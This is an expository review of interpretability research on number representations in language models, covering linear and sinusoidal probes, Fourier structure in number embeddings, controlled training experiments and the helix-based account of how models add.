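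These results are consistent with the high R² of the earlier probes. The last digit repeats every ten numbers and is almost uncorrelated with the number's logarithm, so a probe fitted to the logarithm would give it little weight. A model could represent the last digit perfectly without noticeably raising that probe's R².

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, also found separate directions for properties other than size. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematical text, the direction separating odd from even numbers was almost at a right angle (88.8 degrees) to the direction for magnitude. The angle for prime versus composite numbers was 68.8 degrees, which is consistent with primes becoming less common as numbers grow. But the study covered only the numbers 1 to 9, and some of its sentences about parity mentioned the property before the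 number, such as "The set of odd numbers includes three". The activation at "three" may carry information from the earlier word "odd", so the parity direction may partly reflect the context rather than the number.

### The same embeddings under four probes

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, compared probes on identical data and scored them on exact values. They used models from three open families, Llama 3 (Meta), Phi 4 (Microsoft) and OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI), which all have a separate token for each integer from 0 to 999. They probed the input embeddings, the fixed vectors that the models look up before the first layer, so surrounding text could not affect the results.

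This leaves only one vector per number, so an ordinary classification probe won't work, because it can't learn the weights for 42 if the only example of 42 is in the test set. The researchers divided the numbers into 20 groups of 50, held out each group in turn and fitted the probes on the others. A probe could then succeed only by learning a pattern that extends to numbers it hadn't seen.

For an embedding x, the first two probes compute a single value:

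linear: ẑ = a·x + b

log-linear: ẑ = exp(a·x + b) − 1

The researchers rounded this value to the nearest integer. The other two probes compute a score for every integer n from 0 to 999 and choose the integer with the highest score:

score(n) = (W_in x) · (W_out c_n)

Here c_n is a fixed code for the integer n, which is n written in base 2 for the binary probe and the sines and cosines of n at fixed frequencies for the sinusoidal probe. The learned matrices are W_in, which reduces the embedding to 100 dimensions, and W_out, which maps the code into the same space. A dot product then compares the two.

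The sinusoidal probe is still linear in the activation. Rearranging the formula gives

score(n) = w_n · x, where w_n = W_inᵀ W_out c_n

so this is a linear classifier whose 1,000 weight vectors are no longer free. Two matrices and the code generate all of them, which means that a probe fitted without 42 still has weights for 42. Compared with the regression probe, what has changed is the code for the target. The final choice of the highest score is the only nonlinear step, as it was for the digits on a circle.

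Exact scoring is much stricter than R². For the integers from 0 to 999, a regression probe with an R² of 0.99 has a typical error of about 29. If its errors were normally distributed, it would round to the right integer only about 1.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing.

The sinusoidal probe was the most accurate of the four in almost every model and often close to perfect. In Llama 3 1B, the researchers list only four numbers it decoded incorrectly (0, 4, 977 and 999), an accuracy of 99.6 percent. As controls, they replaced the embeddings with random vectors and, separately, shuffled the embeddings among the numbers. Accuracy fell to zero in both cases. The shuffled control is especially informative because it keeps every vector and removes only the relation between the vectors and the order of the numbers.

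The binary probe has the same form as the sinusoidal probe but did worse, so the choice of code matters. Binary digits are also periodic, but they jump between 0 and 1 and repeat only at powers of two. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the sinusoidal code gives the probe more columns to combine than the binary code, which needs only ten digits for 1,000 numbers.

Kadlčík and colleagues show that a linear readout of the value misses most of the precision in these embeddings. They present this result as contradicting the linear account, but it doesn't rule out a straight direction for magnitude. A generalized helix, which has one straight coordinate and several Fourier features, would fit both sets of findings. The two studies also probed different things. Zhu and colleagues read numbers of up to ten digits from activations inside the model, after it had combined several tokens,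 while Kadlčík and colleagues read the embeddings of single tokens, before any computation.

### Why a neural-network probe may not help

An MLP probe's failure to beat a linear probe can suggest that the code is linear, since an MLP can also compute curved functions. It doesn't prove this, because the comparison covers only the functions that the MLP learned from the available data.

Suppose a model holds the numbers from 0 to 99 as a straight coordinate with an error of up to 3, and a circle that gives the last digit exactly. If the straight coordinate gives 44 and the circle gives 7, the number must be 47, because 37 and 57 are too far away. To decode the number, a probe has to move the rough estimate to the nearest number with the right last digit. The last digit plotted against the number is a sawtooth with ten teeth, and numbers of up to ten digits would require a similar correction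 at every decimal place. Zhu and colleagues' MLP would have had to learn these corrections from 7,200 training problems. A linear trend already explains nearly all the variance, so the MLP could reach a low training loss without learning them.

The researchers built a repeating pattern into the sinusoidal probe, so the probe doesn't have to learn it. But the probe will find a precise encoding of numbers only if that encoding has roughly the form they assumed.

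### Misread numbers and wrong sums

Kadlčík and colleagues next compared the probe's errors with the models' arithmetic errors. The models added pairs of numbers from 1 to 499 and subtracted smaller numbers from larger ones up to 999, with no worked examples in the prompt. The last column gives the share of wrong additions in which the sinusoidal probe misread at least one input.

| Model | Wrong additions | Wrong subtractions | Wrong additions with a misread input |
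|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 28.08% | 39.12% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 0.36% | 21.34% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 0.17% | 41.22% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.05% | 0.37% | – |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 1.42% | 4.61% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 0.15% | 1.24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 0.01% | 8.01% |
| Phi 4 15B | 0.00% | 0.00% | – |

The researchers take these shares as a sign that the quality of the embeddings affects arithmetic. The shares are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a probe that misreads many numbers will misread an input in many wrong sums by chance. For Llama 3 1B, we can calculate a baseline from the four misread numbers. Only one of them, 4, can be an input in the addition task. It occurs in 0.4 percent of all sums but in 4.61 percent of the wrong ones, more than eleven times the baseline. In subtraction, 4, 977 and 999 occur in 0.6 percent of all problems but in only 0.39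 percent of the wrong ones, so there is no excess. Even in addition, the probe read both inputs correctly in about 95 percent of the model's errors, and most of those errors must have some other cause.

To test the connection directly, the researchers froze the sinusoidal probe for Llama 3 1B and adjusted the embeddings of the four misread numbers until they fitted the probe's pattern better. The model's error rate then fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent on additions in which one of the four numbers was an input or the answer, and from 8.5 to 7.7 percent on multiplications. This suggests that the model uses the wave pattern that the probe finds. But roughly three-quarters of the addition errors remained, and the test covered only four tokens in one model, a scale Kadlčík and colleagues call anecdotal. They also report no comparison with an equally large change to the embeddings in some other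 direction.

### The OLMo 2 32B exception

OLMo 2 32B got 0.05 percent of additions wrong, fewer than any other model in the table except Phi 4, but the sinusoidal probe read its embeddings poorly. Principal component analysis showed little of the regular wave pattern visible in the other models, and a Fourier transform did not show a few dominant frequencies. The smaller OLMo 2 models do have the pattern, so the model family alone can't explain the exception.

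This model's arithmetic makes it very unlikely that it represents numbers imprecisely, though a researcher who had only the probe's score might conclude that it does. The probe tests whether waves fitted to some numbers' embeddings predict the embeddings of others, and an irregular arrangement will fail this test however distinct the 1,000 vectors are. The model might, for instance, convert each irregular vector into a more orderly code in its first layers before adding, which probes on the input embeddings could not detect. A probe that allows for a curve can therefore give a false negative too, if it assumes the wrong curve.

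The obvious next step is to probe the model's later layers. In *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended the sinusoidal probes to activations throughout the network, but hardware limits led them to exclude models with more than 30 billion parameters, including this one. Their conclusion that number representations are nearly universal therefore leaves out the one known exception.

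Part of their evidence for universality also needs careful interpretation. They ranked the Fourier frequencies in each model's number embeddings and found that all the models agreed perfectly on the top 63, but they chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff with perfect agreement. Their comparison with other tokens is more convincing. For every pair of models, the geometry of number embeddings was more similar than that of a random sample of other tokens.

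### From embeddings to sentences

Štefánik and colleagues first probed sums of the form x₁ + x₂, reading the second number from each layer and testing on numbers absent from the training set. The sinusoidal probe was again more accurate than the earlier kinds. They then probed about 700,000 passages of ordinary text from mathematical word problems, dated documents, medical diagnostic codes and recipes. Some numbers are far more common than others in such text, so they replaced the originals with integers drawn evenly from the model's vocabulary. This also means that a probe can't predict the number from the words around it.

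Each layer of six models had its own probe, which was tested on 100 held-out numbers. Accuracy was above 90 percent in most cases and above 70 percent in all but three. Most of the scores under 80 percent came from the first or last layer. Because a probe adds errors of its own, these figures are lower bounds on how precisely the models represent the numbers.

Probes trained on natural text also worked on sums, but probes trained on sums did not transfer well to natural text. A probe trained on synthetic text can evidently fit features of the template along with the number, and testing it on more examples from the same template won't reveal this. The same concern applies to the probes of Zhu and colleagues, which were trained on addition prompts that all used one fixed question.

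Probes transferred well between neighbouring layers. In three models, a probe trained on all layers but one was 95 to 100 percent accurate on the omitted layer when that layer was an intermediate one. The first and last layers were different. In Llama 3 1B, the intermediate layers used only a few waves, while the input and output embeddings spread each number over many more. The researchers suggest that the output layer has to keep tokens far apart to make confident predictions, whereas the intermediate layers can work with fewer, more informative features. If a model can change its number code this way after the first layer, OLMo 2 32B could still have a regular code internally.

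### One wave per feature

The 2026 revision of the study, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, introduces a simpler probe. The original sinusoidal probe fixes a set of frequencies in advance and lets W_out mix them freely. The new one gives each feature k a single wave and learns its amplitude a, frequency f and phase φ:

score(n) = Σ_k (w_k · x) a_k sin(f_k n + φ_k)

The probe is again linear in the activation x. A penalty on the amplitudes pushes most of them towards zero, so the probe keeps only the waves needed for the fit.

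Štefánik and colleagues studied numbers too long for a single token, such as 123456789, which takes three tokens in these models. They used sinusoidal probes to test whether the activation at a later token still contains information about the earlier ones. The probe recovered the immediately preceding token with 99 percent accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, which begin at a billion, and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

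The sinusoidal probe was compared with TunedLens, a general-purpose method that learns a linear map from a layer's activation to the model's output vocabulary. TunedLens recovered number pieces at most two tokens back, and then only about half the time, although it could still detect other kinds of words five tokens later. Its results alone would suggest that the models keep information about earlier digits for fewer tokens than information about words. Both methods start from a linear map of the activation, so flexibility can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the sinusoidal probe uses the regular relation between numbers.

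The probes can also read the answers to calculations, with more than 80 percent accuracy for multiplication. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe for at least one layer read the correct result in 26.3 percent of the multiplications that the model got wrong, and in 94.4 percent of the wrong divisions. These percentages probably overstate how often the model represented the correct answer, because testing every layer gave the probes many chances to be right.

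Steering provides better evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. For each possible answer, the researchers started from a random vector and adjusted it until the probe read it as that number. They then blended the vector for the correct answer into the activations on problems the model had got wrong. This corrected up to 30 percent of the multiplication errors and up to 42 percent of the division errors. The vectors came from the probe alone, so the later layers must respond to at least part of the pattern that the probe reads. These are best-case figures, since the researchers chose the blend strength separately for each layer, operation and probe. The method also requires knowing the right answer beforehand.

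The one-wave-per-feature probe was also tested on weekdays, months and the number words from "one" to "ten". Because there are only seven weekdays, each had to be identified by a probe trained on the other six. The probe identified six of the seven days and eleven of the twelve months in every model. The earlier sinusoidal probe identified three to seven days and five to ten months, depending on the model. On the number words, the one-wave-per-feature probe identified only five to eight of the ten. These are the best held-out results for each probe, and with so few words a difference of one or two means little.

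The errors on days and months always fell on the first word in the list, Monday or January. When the researchers reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December. They suspect that the probe's formula fails at position zero.

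## Controlled training: periodic structure that a linear probe cannot use

Probes on released models can find waves in number embeddings but can't show where the waves came from, because each developer chose the training text, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer together. Fu, Zhou and colleagues trained their own small models so that they could change one of these at a time. Their paper, *Convergent Evolution*, distinguishes between the presence of a wave and what a linear probe can read. A model's number embeddings can contain a strong wave with a period of ten even if a linear probe can't read a number's last digit from them.

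### Spikes that appear without a model

The experiments use the input embeddings of the integers from 0 to 999. If e(n) is the embedding of n, and N is how many numbers there are, the discrete Fourier transform measures the wave with frequency ν:

F_ν = (1/√N) × Σ e(n) e^(−2πiνn)

The sum runs over all n, and the complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine. A coordinate of F_ν is large if the matching embedding coordinate rises and falls with frequency ν as n increases. The power ‖F_ν‖² is the sum of the squared magnitudes of these coordinates, and a spike at period T is a peak in the power at ν = 1/T.

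Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, models such as Mamba that don't use attention, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. The same spikes appeared when they used no model and replaced each number's embedding with the frequency of its token in the training text.

The likely reason is that people write round numbers more often than others. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, counted more than 1.7 million numbers in a British corpus. The number 100 occurred 14,819 times, 99 occurred 881 times and 101 occurred 429 times. With magnitude and other kinds of roundness held fixed, being a multiple of ten raised a number's expected frequency about twelvefold. A jump in frequency at every tenth number is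 enough to produce all three spikes, at periods 10, 5 and 2, because waves with each of those periods peak at every tenth number.

This weakens one piece of evidence from released models. Štefánik and colleagues reported that model families agree on the strongest Fourier frequencies, but this agreement could come partly from shared rounding habits in the training text rather than from a shared, precise number code. Their sinusoidal probes also succeeded on held-out numbers, which is stronger evidence.

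### Scatter between classes and within them

All numbers that leave the same remainder on division by T form a residue class. With T = 10, the classes are the ten possible last digits. Fu and colleagues fitted linear classification probes to these classes, and proved a theorem about how a probe's success relates to the total power at period T and its harmonics:

Φ_T = ‖F_(1/T)‖² + ‖F_(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F_((T−1)/T)‖²

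If Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can classify the remainders above chance, but a large Φ_T does not guarantee that one can. For any amount of power, some set of embeddings has more than that amount and still leaves every linear classifier very close to chance.

The proof compares two kinds of scatter. Between-class scatter, S_B, describes how far the average embedding of each residue class lies from the average of all the embeddings. Within-class scatter, S_W, describes how far individual embeddings lie from their own class average. Every wave counted in Φ_T has the same value at all the numbers in a class, so its Fourier sum depends only on the class averages. This leads to the identity

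Tr(S_B) = Φ_T / N

where Tr(S_B), the trace, is the mean squared distance of the class averages from the overall average. Fourier power therefore measures how far apart the classes are centred, and is unaffected by how widely each class spreads around its centre. A probe depends on both.

When Φ_T is zero, all the class averages are equal. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that this is exactly the condition under which no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. A linear predictor can still be more accurate than a constant guess. On the earlier circle of ten digits, for example, the power at period 2 is zero, yet a well-chosen straight line correctly classifies six digits as even or odd. Training a probe to minimise the usual convex loss would not find that line. The theorem's "above chance" therefore applies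 to probes trained in this way, but not to every possible line.

For the other half of the theorem, Fu and colleagues construct embeddings that are single numbers:

e(n) = A × r + B × m

Here r is the remainder of n on division by T, and m is the quotient. With T = 5, for example, 17 has remainder 2 and quotient 3. For the numbers 0 to 24 with A = 5 and B = 0.2, the numbers with remainder 0 (0, 5, 10, 15 and 20) sit at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and those with remainder 1 start at 5. The five remainder classes form tight groups, and a linear probe identifies every remainder.

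When B rises to 11, the same five numbers sit at 0, 11, 22, 33 and 44, with members of the other classes between them. From left to right, the line begins 0, 1, 2, 5, 3, 6, 4, 7, 10. A linear probe with five scores can cut the line into at most five stretches and assign one class to each, because each score plotted against position is a straight line, and the highest of five straight lines changes at most four times. The best such cut gets 9 of the 25 numbers right, or 36 percent, while guessing would get 20 percent.

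In both versions, neighbouring class averages are 5 apart, so the between-class scatter is 50 and Φ₅ is 25 × 50 = 1,250. The within-class scatter, however, rises from 0.08 to 242. With more numbers, the best linear accuracy falls closer to chance. For last digits and the numbers 0 to 999, it is at most 10.9 percent when B is large enough.

The direction of the scatter matters as much as its size. The *Convergent Evolution* project page describes A and B as vectors on independent axes, but the example would fail if they were. A probe could give the B axis a weight of zero and read the remainder perfectly, however large B became. The construction works because both terms share one line. For real embeddings, Fu and colleagues use a measure from Fisher's discriminant analysis, the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any single direction. If s_max and s_min are the within-class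 variances in the noisiest and quietest directions, they prove that

Φ_T / (N (T−1) s_max) ≤ best ratio ≤ Φ_T / (N s_min)

When s_max is thousands of times s_min, the same Fourier power is compatible with excellent separation or almost none.

### Four architectures and the same text

To see whether this happens in practice, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, all with the Llama 3 tokenizer. They trained a transformer and two linear recurrent networks, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, which keep a running summary of the text and update it by a largely linear rule. They also trained an LSTM, an older recurrent network that updates its summary through nonlinear gates.

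They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the accuracy of random guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A κ of 0 means accuracy at chance level and 100 percent means perfect accuracy, whatever the number of classes. Each score is the average of 30 runs, from three random seeds with ten-fold cross-validation, so each probe is tested on numbers it was not fitted to.

| Embeddings | Fourier power Φ₁₀ | Best variance ratio, T = 10 | κ, odd or even | κ, last digit |
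|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 33.8 | 23.3 | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 24.6 | 20.0 | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | 337.4 | 0.29 | 9 | 2 |
| Token frequencies only | 94.0 | 0.05 | 4 | 3 |

The transformer's κ of 85 means that its probe gets 87 percent of last digits right, while the LSTM's probe gets about 12 percent. The LSTM has ten times the transformer's Fourier power, but power alone does not show how separable the classes are, since doubling every embedding would quadruple the power without changing separability. The variance ratio does not depend on scale, and it is about 80 times smaller in the LSTM. The LSTM's within-class scatter is also very uneven, with 8,569 times as much variance in the noisiest direction as in the quietest, compared with 122 times in the transformer.

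A spike at period 10 requires only that one class differ from the other nine. A probe that recognised every multiple of ten and guessed among the remaining digits for all other numbers would be right 20 percent of the time, for a κ of 11. The LSTM's probe scores lower than that. Fu and colleagues note that the LSTM's spectrum closely resembles the spectrum of the token frequencies, and suggest that its embeddings hold little information about numbers beyond how common they are.

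The embeddings have 1,024 coordinates and there are only 1,000 numbers, so unless the embeddings are unusually aligned, the numbers are linearly separable into any classes, even random ones. The LSTM therefore does not quite match the case in the theorem, where no good linear classifier exists. Its probes do not learn a rule from 900 numbers that carries over to the other 100.

### Missing or hidden

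The LSTM might still represent remainders in a curved form that only a nonlinear probe could read. Fu and colleagues tested this with an MLP probe with 64 hidden units and a kernel probe, which classifies a number by its similarity to the training examples. For last digits, the MLP probe reached a κ of 2.5 on the LSTM and 84 on the transformer, while the kernel probe reached 2.7 and 90. Both probes also failed to separate odd from even numbers in the LSTM, with κ below 5. These results suggest that the LSTM's embeddings lack a regular code for remainders.

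These probes miss information that is present in the transformer, so their results don't settle the question. A number's last digit determines its remainder on division by 5. The linear last-digit probe is right 87 percent of the time, so merging its ten answers into five would give a κ of at least 84 for remainders mod 5. But when Fu and colleagues fitted probes directly to those remainders, the linear probe had a κ of only 63.5, the MLP 62.5 and the kernel probe 65.4.

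This shortfall probably has a geometric cause. A class such as "remainder 2" contains numbers ending in 2 and in 7, which lie on opposite sides of a circle with period 10. Their average is the centre of the circle, as it is for the other four classes, so the period-10 wave contributes nothing to the between-class scatter for T = 5. A linear probe has to rely on the period-5 part of the code. The ten-way probe avoids this problem by giving 2 and 7 separate scores, and it accurately reads the last digit, which determines the remainder. An MLP could learn to combine the two groups, but with about 900 training numbers it evidently did not.

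### What the training text contributes

The researchers then kept the same transformer and optimizer but changed the training text, or how much of it the model could process at once.

| Training condition | κ, odd or even | κ, last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.1 | 85.4 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 93.5 | 72.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 88.7 | 51.7 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 71.7 | 40.6 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 94.1 | 77.2 |
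| At most 2 numbers visible together | 89.6 | 53.0 |
| Each number isolated from the others | 85.9 | 45.0 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 70.7 | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled at random | −5.9 | 1.2 |

To isolate numbers, Fu and colleagues changed which tokens could attend to each other without changing the text. In the swapped condition, they kept each sequence's words but replaced its numbers with a run of numbers from elsewhere in the corpus. This preserved the order in which numbers tend to follow one another but broke their connection to the surrounding words. In the resampled condition, they drew every number independently according to its overall frequency, so its neighbours gave no information about it.

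The Fourier spikes persisted through all of these changes, including resampling, which reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. Overall frequencies are thus enough to produce the spikes, but the probe's ability to read the last digit depends on what appears near each number. Karkada and colleagues derived waves from a translation symmetry in co-occurrence, and the resampled text has no co-occurrence pattern among numbers to which such a symmetry could apply. A spike at period 10 is therefore not evidence that their mechanism operates in number tokens.

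The probe's success depends on more than one source of information. A model trained on text where no two numbers appear together still reaches a κ of 45, presumably because some words accompany certain kinds of number. Allowing eight numbers together recovers most of the gap to 85. However, isolating each number also shortens the context available to the model, so part of the drop from 85 to 45 may come from the lost context and not from the lost numbers.

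### Architecture and optimizer

All three successful architectures learned readable remainders with either Muon or the more common AdamW, two optimizers (algorithms that update a model's weights). For the last digit, Muon gave a higher κ than AdamW in the transformer (85.4 against 72.1) and in Gated DeltaNet (77.8 against 69.7), but a lower one in Mamba-2 (76.7 against 80.1). In the Muon runs, AdamW still updated the embeddings, so Muon could only have affected them through the other layers. Muon's learning rate for those layers was also ten times higher, so it is difficult to say how much of the difference is due to the optimizer.

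The LSTM comparison has confounds too. Outside its embeddings, the LSTM has 101 million parameters against the transformer's 189 million. Cutting it from 12 layers to 4 left its κ for the last digit at 2. With residual connections, which make each layer add to a running total as in a transformer, the 12-layer LSTM reached a κ of 85 for odd and even numbers and 39 for the last digit, and the unevenness of its within-class scatter fell from 8,569 to 1,048. Recurrence with nonlinear gates therefore does not rule out a readable code. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* also found that small LSTMs outperformed a transformer of matched capacity on a set of synthetic tasks that included modular arithmetic. The plain LSTM more plausibly failed because it learned little about numbers from this text than because it cannot represent them.

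### Learning from addition alone

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on only addition problems. With numbers of up to nine digits, κ was at least 99.7 for odd and even numbers, remainders mod 5 and last digits, under both optimizers. With numbers of up to three digits, none of four training runs produced a κ above 6 on any of these.

They attribute this to the tokenizer. It splits long numbers into tokens of three digits each, and the model produces the sum one token at a time. To add 123,700 and 456,600, it must output 580 and then 300, the remainder of 700 + 600 on division by 1,000. Each output token requires addition mod 1,000, sometimes with a carry. Because the model uses the same vectors for its inputs and its output scores, training directly pushes the number embeddings to represent remainders mod 1,000, and with them the periods that divide 1,000. When both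 numbers and their sum fit in single tokens, no sum wraps around, so the task favours no particular period.

Nine-digit and three-digit addition differ in more than their tokens, so the researchers also trained on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The model learned remainders that a linear probe could read when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers had a single token. Models trained on addition in base 15 learned remainders mod 3, 5 and 15 instead of the mod 2, 5 and 10 learned in base 10, while probes performed at chance on models trained in base 16.

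One of the three-digit runs shows that a failed probe can be misleading. After 1.6 to 2 billion tokens of training, the model's accuracy on unseen sums jumped, but the linear probe's κ for the last digit was −5. To add unseen pairs correctly, a model must somehow distinguish numbers that end in different digits. Its embeddings evidently supported this without a periodic code that a probe could extend to new numbers. The embeddings of OLMo 2 32B seem to do the same.

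### Beyond 300 million parameters

These experiments change the training and measure the result, so they support causal claims that comparisons of released models can't. The claims are strongest where the effect is large, as with resampled numbers, residual connections and the tokenizer. Smaller differences are less certain because the 30 runs behind each score seem to repeat the probe but not the training, so they don't show how much κ would vary between models trained the same way. The three-digit addition runs suggest that the training seed can matter a good deal.

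The results also vary with model size. In the 300-million-parameter models, probes for remainders mod 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance, often slightly below it. Fu and colleagues ran the same linear probe on eight released models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The probe read remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in all eight, so the weakness at mod 5 disappears. For remainders mod 3, κ was −4 in the smallest GPT-2, 34 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 99.8 in Llama 3 8B. DeepSeek-V3, the largest, reached 84 for mod 7 and 92 for mod 9. These models differ in training text and architecture as well as size, and the controlled runs don't show which of the three made the difference.

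These measurements all describe the embeddings, before the model has computed anything. A model could have perfectly readable remainders there and still add by a method other than the proposed Clock algorithm, which rotates around circles.

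## Addition with numbers on a helix

To learn how a language model adds, researchers have to trace the numbers through its layers and change them along the way. In the most detailed account from this work, language models represent each number as a point on a helix and add by rotating around the helix's circles. The idea began with research on much smaller networks.

### Circles in small networks

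Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The training set held 30 percent of all possible pairs. The network first memorised these, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to answer the remaining pairs correctly as well. Its embeddings consisted almost entirely of a few Fourier features, five of which mattered for its answers. For each of the five, the network placed both inputs on a circle, computed the point for their sum, and gave each candidate answer c a score proportional to

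cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the feature's frequency. All five cosines peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. A weighted sum of them explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*, because it adds angles as a clock hand adds hours. They also trained a variant with constant attention weights on addition modulo 59. Its embeddings formed circles too, so the researchers could not have identified its algorithm from the embeddings alone. The variant averaged the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the line identifies the answer. These lines cut the disc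 into slices, so the researchers called this the Pizza algorithm. When they kept only one circle of the variant's embeddings, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75 percent.

Researchers disagree about whether these are really two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of neurons across hundreds of trained circuits. They argue that both architectures implement the same algorithm with geometrically equivalent representations.

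In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on ordinary sums of numbers up to 260, reaching 99.7 percent accuracy. They then separated the fast waves in its layers' outputs, with periods of about ten or less, from the slow ones. Removing the slow waves from the MLPs cut accuracy to 36 percent and left errors of 10, 50 or 100. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers cut accuracy to 78 percent, with errors of less than 6. The slow waves therefore supply the rough size of the answer, and the fast ones its last digit.

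The pretrained embeddings mattered for learning this method. GPT-2-small reached only 54 percent accuracy when trained on the same sums from scratch. When it started with frozen number embeddings from a pretrained model, it reached 100 percent in all five training runs.

### Fitting a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without further training: GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model received 10,000 sums, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 percent correctly, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98.0 percent. All three models have a single token for every number in the task, including the answers.

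In GPT-J's activations after the first layer, Kantamneni and Tegmark found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. They also found that the first principal component of the numbers from 0 to 99 rose in a nearly straight line. They combined the two observations in one formula:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The matrix C assigns each of the nine functions a direction in activation space. The function sin(2πa/2) contributes nothing, because it is zero for every whole number a. By the span rule, a regression probe could read the number a perfectly from an exact helix of this kind.

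Kantamneni and Tegmark used some judgement in choosing the periods. They included a period of 100 partly because its wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The peak at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361, though later tests supported it.

To fit the helix at a given layer, they took the activations at the token for *a*, reduced them to 100 dimensions with PCA, and used linear regression to predict the reduced activations from the nine functions. They then reversed the PCA to express the result in the model's full activation space.

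A good fit shows only that the activations resemble a helix. To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number, a′ + b, and replaced the activation at a′ with the fitted helix point for a. They measured how much this raised the logit (the model's raw score for a token) of the correct answer to a + b. They compared the helix with the real activation for a and with three other approximations: the circles without the straight coordinate, the first nine principal components, and a ninth-degree polynomial in a. They repeated the comparison on five other tasks. The table gives each method's effect at its best layer.

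| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix reproduces 86 percent of the real activation's effect, while the polynomial reproduces only 37 percent. Both curves use nine functions, so curvature alone doesn't explain the difference, and the repeating waves must matter. Without its linear coordinate, the helix reproduces only slightly less of the effect.

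On the last three tasks, the helix does worse than PCA. PCA doesn't require the components to form a particular shape, so they must include information about the number that GPT-J uses for these tasks and the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J uses the helix for addition but may use additional structure for other tasks.

Their controls make overfitting an unlikely explanation for the addition result. The helix still outperformed PCA when they fitted it to 80 percent of the numbers and patched in the other 20 percent. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the patched helix had no relevant effect. Deleting the helix directions from the activation for the number *a* damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole activation.

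### Why a straight coordinate adds poorly

One direction in GPT-J's activations already contains the number, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model could add using that direction alone, without circles. They fitted a straight line to the first 50 principal components of the activations for the numbers from 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. They then added the positions of two numbers along this line and checked whether the result was closest to the position of the correct sum. For sums below 100, this method gave the correct sum less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 percent of the time.

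The size of the errors explains the failure. Over the numbers 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the sum of two numbers has a typical error of about 2.2, and rounding it gives the right answer about 18 percent of the time.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the test as preliminary. It shows that this line is too imprecise for exact addition. That fits their conjecture that the circles act as a kind of error correction, but does not show that training produced the circles for this reason.

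### Rotating 27 by 15

On the period-10 circle, each step of one is 36 degrees, so 27 is at 252 degrees and 15 is at 180. Their angles add up to 432 degrees, or 72 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2, so the answer must end in 2. On the period-100 circle, each step is 3.6 degrees, so 27 is at 97.2 degrees and 15 is at 54. These angles add up to 151.2 degrees, the position of 42. With an error of up to ten degrees here, the answer could be any number from 40 to 44, but only 42 ends in 2. The straight coordinate has to separate 42 from 142, because they have the same position on all four circles.

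To compute the new point from the coordinates of the old ones, the model needs the angle-sum identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

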